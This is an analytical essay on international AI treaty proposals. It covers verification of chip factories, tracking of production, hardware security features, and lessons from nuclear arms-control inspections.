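Article VI sets the condition on factories. A technical body created by the treaty would monitor production from the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through packaging, testing and assembly, and would track each chip until it reached a declared data centre. Any facility where tracking is "not feasible or implemented" would have to halt production of AI chips until the technical body declared the monitoring acceptable.

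The condition therefore concerns where chips are, not what features they have. A factory could keep making chips with no location check, meter or licence check as long as inspectors tracked every chip, but it would have to stop if it kept inspectors out, even if its chips had all three features.

The draft does mention chip security features elsewhere. Article VII lists on-chip mechanisms, resident inspectors, cameras and power measurements among the ways to check how data centres use their chips. A note on whistleblowers mentions chips made "without mandated security features", although no article mandates any. The technical body could probably add such a requirement later, because the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex. The draft relies on inspectors at first because owners could probably bypass the security of current chips. It estimates that features able to withstand secret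 cheating by a state are two to five years away.

Article VI would also let the United States and China, the treaty's first governing members, cap the world's annual output of AI chips. The cap would let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile. This would greatly slow the spread of any feature introduced later. If the world's stock of computing power stopped growing and chips lasted five years, half of the stock would still lack the feature after two and a half years. If the stock kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, about 10% would still lack it.

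If monitoring proved infeasible, the draft's fallback is to ban new AI chips altogether. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, develop this idea as a "Chip Production Moratorium". They also rate how ready various measures are:

| Measure | Readiness | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiably shut down chip factories | High | No technical hurdles |
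| Watch and inspect working factories | Medium | Significant effort needed |
| "Verify that new chips have HEMs to spec" (HEMs are hardware-enabled mechanisms) | Low | No working prototypes, or important details undefined |

Rival states could confirm a factory shutdown from satellite images and electricity use, without entering the building. Checking that a working factory builds a particular circuit correctly is much harder. The low rating seems harsh for a location check, which has worked in rudimentary form on an H100, but it is fair for tamper-resistant meters and licence checks.

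A moratorium would also give up every benefit of new chips, including the benefits of safer chips. Barnett and colleagues argue that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly even without controls on existing chips or on research into better algorithms. That is doubtful, given how much computing power already exists and how quickly algorithms improve.

### Treaties that would require features

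Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would reach required features in stages. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

1. Each advanced AI chip gets a unique identifier and an entry in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
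2. Companies record every handover, and auditors make random checks from factories to data centres. If a chip goes missing, its last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Member states require new chips to have security features. These could include protected enclaves, location checks, limits on links and remote enforcement.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not meet international safeguards on AI development.

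The third phase is a full manufacturing condition, but Belfield does not specify who would test the finished chips or what would happen to a factory whose chips failed. This phase comes late in the plan because the features need more research. The plan also depends on a small group of producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China would probably not be in the group, at least initially, so its factories could keep making chips without the features.

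*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) covers enforcement in more detail. Under its proposal, chipmakers would need a licence to produce more than a set quantity of AI chips, and governments would divide a global quota among them. Factories would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger. National regulators, with help from international inspectors, would compare the ledger with actual output and shipping data. Penalties could include fines, loss of the licence, a ban on buying essential equipment and plant closure.

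These audits are modelled on Good Manufacturing Practice, the standards that drug regulators use to assess a factory's hygiene, equipment and records. Auditors would check a chip factory's reported output, its compliance with the licence, and the security of the plant and its computers. Al Ramiah and colleagues separately propose that an international body certify hardware designs that cap a chip's computation. A treaty could combine the two by licensing factories to make only chips with certified designs.

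Drug regulation is a useful precedent because it makes permission to manufacture depend on regular inspection of the process. But drug inspectors mostly look for carelessness and shortcuts, while treaty inspectors would also have to consider that a company and its government might be working together to deceive them. In that case, well-kept records would prove little unless someone examined the chips.

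### Inspecting a working factory

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes factory inspection among its ten methods. Inspectors would establish how many chips a factory makes and check that those chips follow any agreed hardware rules.

Counting would begin with a declaration of the factory's layout, capacity and products. Inspectors would check the building against the plans for undeclared production lines. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests adapting this and other nuclear methods to chip factories, including regular accounts of output, instruments on the production line and monitoring of the exits. Cameras could film the line between visits. Inspectors could also audit the inventory and interview employees, who might reveal an unrecorded night shift.

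To check the hardware, inspectors would need the chip's design as well as the production records. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, countries may have to evaluate one another's designs and test finished chips, since a state could insert a backdoor during production. Testing would mean imaging a random sample of chips in a laboratory and comparing the images with the approved layout.

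The number of sites to monitor looks manageable. According to that report, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. The draft agreement gives an estimate of only two or three plants that support the TSMC process used for most of these chips. Including memory, packaging and assembly plants would raise the total. For comparison, the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

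Inspectors would also have to tell AI chips from the phone and laptop processors that the same factories make. The draft suggests looking for large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. Checking for HBM alone would probably miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR. A treaty could instead identify AI chips by their performance, as US export controls do, but inspectors would then need to study the design or test a working chip.

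Monitoring factory exits would help less with chips than it did with missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile as it left a former missile factory. One person can lift a carrier of 25 wafers, which could hold 1,500 large AI dies at 60 per wafer. Inspectors would therefore need to count wafers inside the factory. Anyone who stole dies would still need to have them packaged, usually with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so monitoring packaging plants would provide another chance to detect the theft.

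### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of using chip features to check compliance with an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. By rough calculations, the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards. But Baker's conclusion assumes, and does not show, that engineers will first develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' data.

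The comparison is strongest for keeping accounts of declared facilities. In both cases, governments would have to oversee private companies, protect sensitive information and track goods with many legitimate uses. The AI supply chain is also more concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of dual-use equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59.

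Nuclear history also supports starting with a modest system. Non-proliferation inspections covered only research reactors before they expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. A registry of AI chips could similarly come before factory inspections.

The strongest system of each type that Baker studied had no known major failures, but there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier IAEA inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite being inspected. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious sites. Article VI of the draft agreement could fail in the same way if it covered only the factories that states declared, so the draft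 also relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Chips are harder to verify than nuclear material in some important ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its radiation, but they can learn little about a chip's functions from its appearance. A chip with a disabled meter looks the same from outside as one with a working meter. A chip's designer might also hide something in it, which is not a risk with uranium.

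The political bargain would also differ from that of the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and asks the others to forgo them. An AI treaty that stopped dangerous training everywhere would have to restrict the most powerful countries as well. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer model, because each side inspected the other. Baker thinks states are currently less willing to accept expensive verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, though this could change if they came to see AI as a more pressing threat.

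### Hidden chips are the weaker point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations in monitored data centres, bringing all new chips into those data centres, and finding existing chips outside them. A manufacturing condition mainly addresses the second problem. If it required safety features in the chips, it could also make monitored data centres easier to police.

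A comparison of eight proposals found that six include some tracking of production, two would cap it, and three include factory inspections. The last figure is too low, since Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose on-site factory inspections. The comparison has no category specifically for checking that new chips contain a required feature, so this has been a minor concern in the treaty literature.

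Koopmanschap and Barten then considered how small a group of chips could be before each kind of control failed. Searching for hidden chips fails first. A data centre of 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but none below that.

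That threshold rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if builders deliberately concealed them.

Such facilities could do a lot of prohibited work. By the draft agreement's figures, 1,000 H100e would reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 10,000 would reach it in just over a day. The limit is deliberately low, but at the same rate 10,000 H100e could complete a run a hundred times larger in about four months. Halting unmonitored production would not prevent this, because the facilities would use chips that already exist.

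Controls on new chips should last longer. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Secret factories would become more feasible if less advanced chips were enough for dangerous AI, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres that used their chips. This argument is convincing for a factory built from scratch, but less reassuring about a declared factory whose government helps it divert chips, because the analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

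### Refusal and withdrawal

Under the draft agreement, members would normally deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to any state that refused to join. Belfield argues that this would be a strong incentive to join because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile. The incentive is much weaker for a country with its own chip factories, which is why China's participation matters so much. It would also weaken for everyone if the treaty slowed chip improvements, as the draft intends, because old chips would stay competitive for longer.

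A member could also leave, though the draft requires 12 months' notice, during which it would have to remove or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A state that wanted to build prohibited AI would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. If a country expelled the inspectors from one data centre of 100,000 H100e, the chips there could pass the draft's training limit in less than three hours and complete a training run 100 times that size in about 12 days.

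The draft mentions, but does not adopt, a licensing scheme that would require every new chip to have a feature that makes it depend on regular approval from several countries. If a state withdrew from the treaty, the others could stop its chips, which tracking alone would not let them do. This would make a sudden breach less useful, provided the licence checks could withstand a state with unlimited access to the chips. But states might refuse to join a treaty that gave others this control over their data centres.

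The draft allows military action, as a last resort, against the AI facilities of any state that tries to build superintelligence, including states that have not joined the treaty. This threat could deter some governments, but making it against a nuclear-armed state would carry enormous risks.

### Leverage and trade secrets

Countries that host the factories would gain leverage over everyone else. Belfield accepts that a chip agreement could attract the same criticism as the NPT, which many see as unfairly dividing privileged states from the rest. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could lose access to chips under rules they had not written. Belfield replies that US export controls already restrict the world market, and an agreement would at least set out how countries could regain access.

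In the draft agreement, the governing members might have more leverage than the hosts. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including a decision that a factory's monitoring was good enough for production to resume. China could therefore keep a TSMC plant closed, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese plant. Fear of retaliation might restrain them, but one would have more to lose than the other. Short-notice inspections would also need both countries' consent, so either could block an inspection of itself.

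Taiwan's position is awkward because it makes most of the chips but is not a member of the United Nations. The draft points out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, though it is not a party to the NPT. A similar arrangement could give inspectors access to TSMC, but it would not give Taiwan a vote on whether its factories could operate.

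TSMC would also have reason to fear Chinese inspectors. China is trying to catch up in chipmaking, so what its inspectors learned about a production process could be worth billions of dollars. The draft would require inspectors to protect confidential information and pass on only what the treaty requires, as the IAEA does. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases to each other. But unlike a base's location, a foundry's methods could help a rival improve its own technology.

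The risk depends on what the treaty verifies. To track output, inspectors need counts of wafers, dies and finished chips, which instruments could supply without revealing much about the manufacturing process. Verifying a safety feature requires the circuit design and laboratory images of the manufactured chip. This may make Article VI easier for industry to accept than a feature requirement.

### Whether monitored data centres make features unnecessary

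The draft would allow no more than 16 H100e together outside monitored sites. Inspectors could watch the chips, measure their power use and data traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If they still had doubts, the owner would have to switch the chips off. These measures don't require special circuits, so on-chip features might seem redundant if inspectors already watched every large data centre.

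*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that inspectors might not need to know where the chips were if on-chip features were secure enough. Features and inspections can therefore partly replace each other. Inspections could begin sooner, but they are intrusive and require staff at every site for as long as the treaty lasts. Secure features would allow fewer inspections and let owners use their chips for more kinds of permitted work.

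Even then, the features might not have to be built in at the chip factory. The same report describes adding a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips. It estimates that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, but inspectors would have to locate the chips first.

Requiring safety features at manufacture would still help when inspectors lose track of chips through theft, smuggling or a state's withdrawal from the treaty. The chips would remain restricted even if their owner switched off cameras or sent inspectors home, but only if the features were tamper-resistant.
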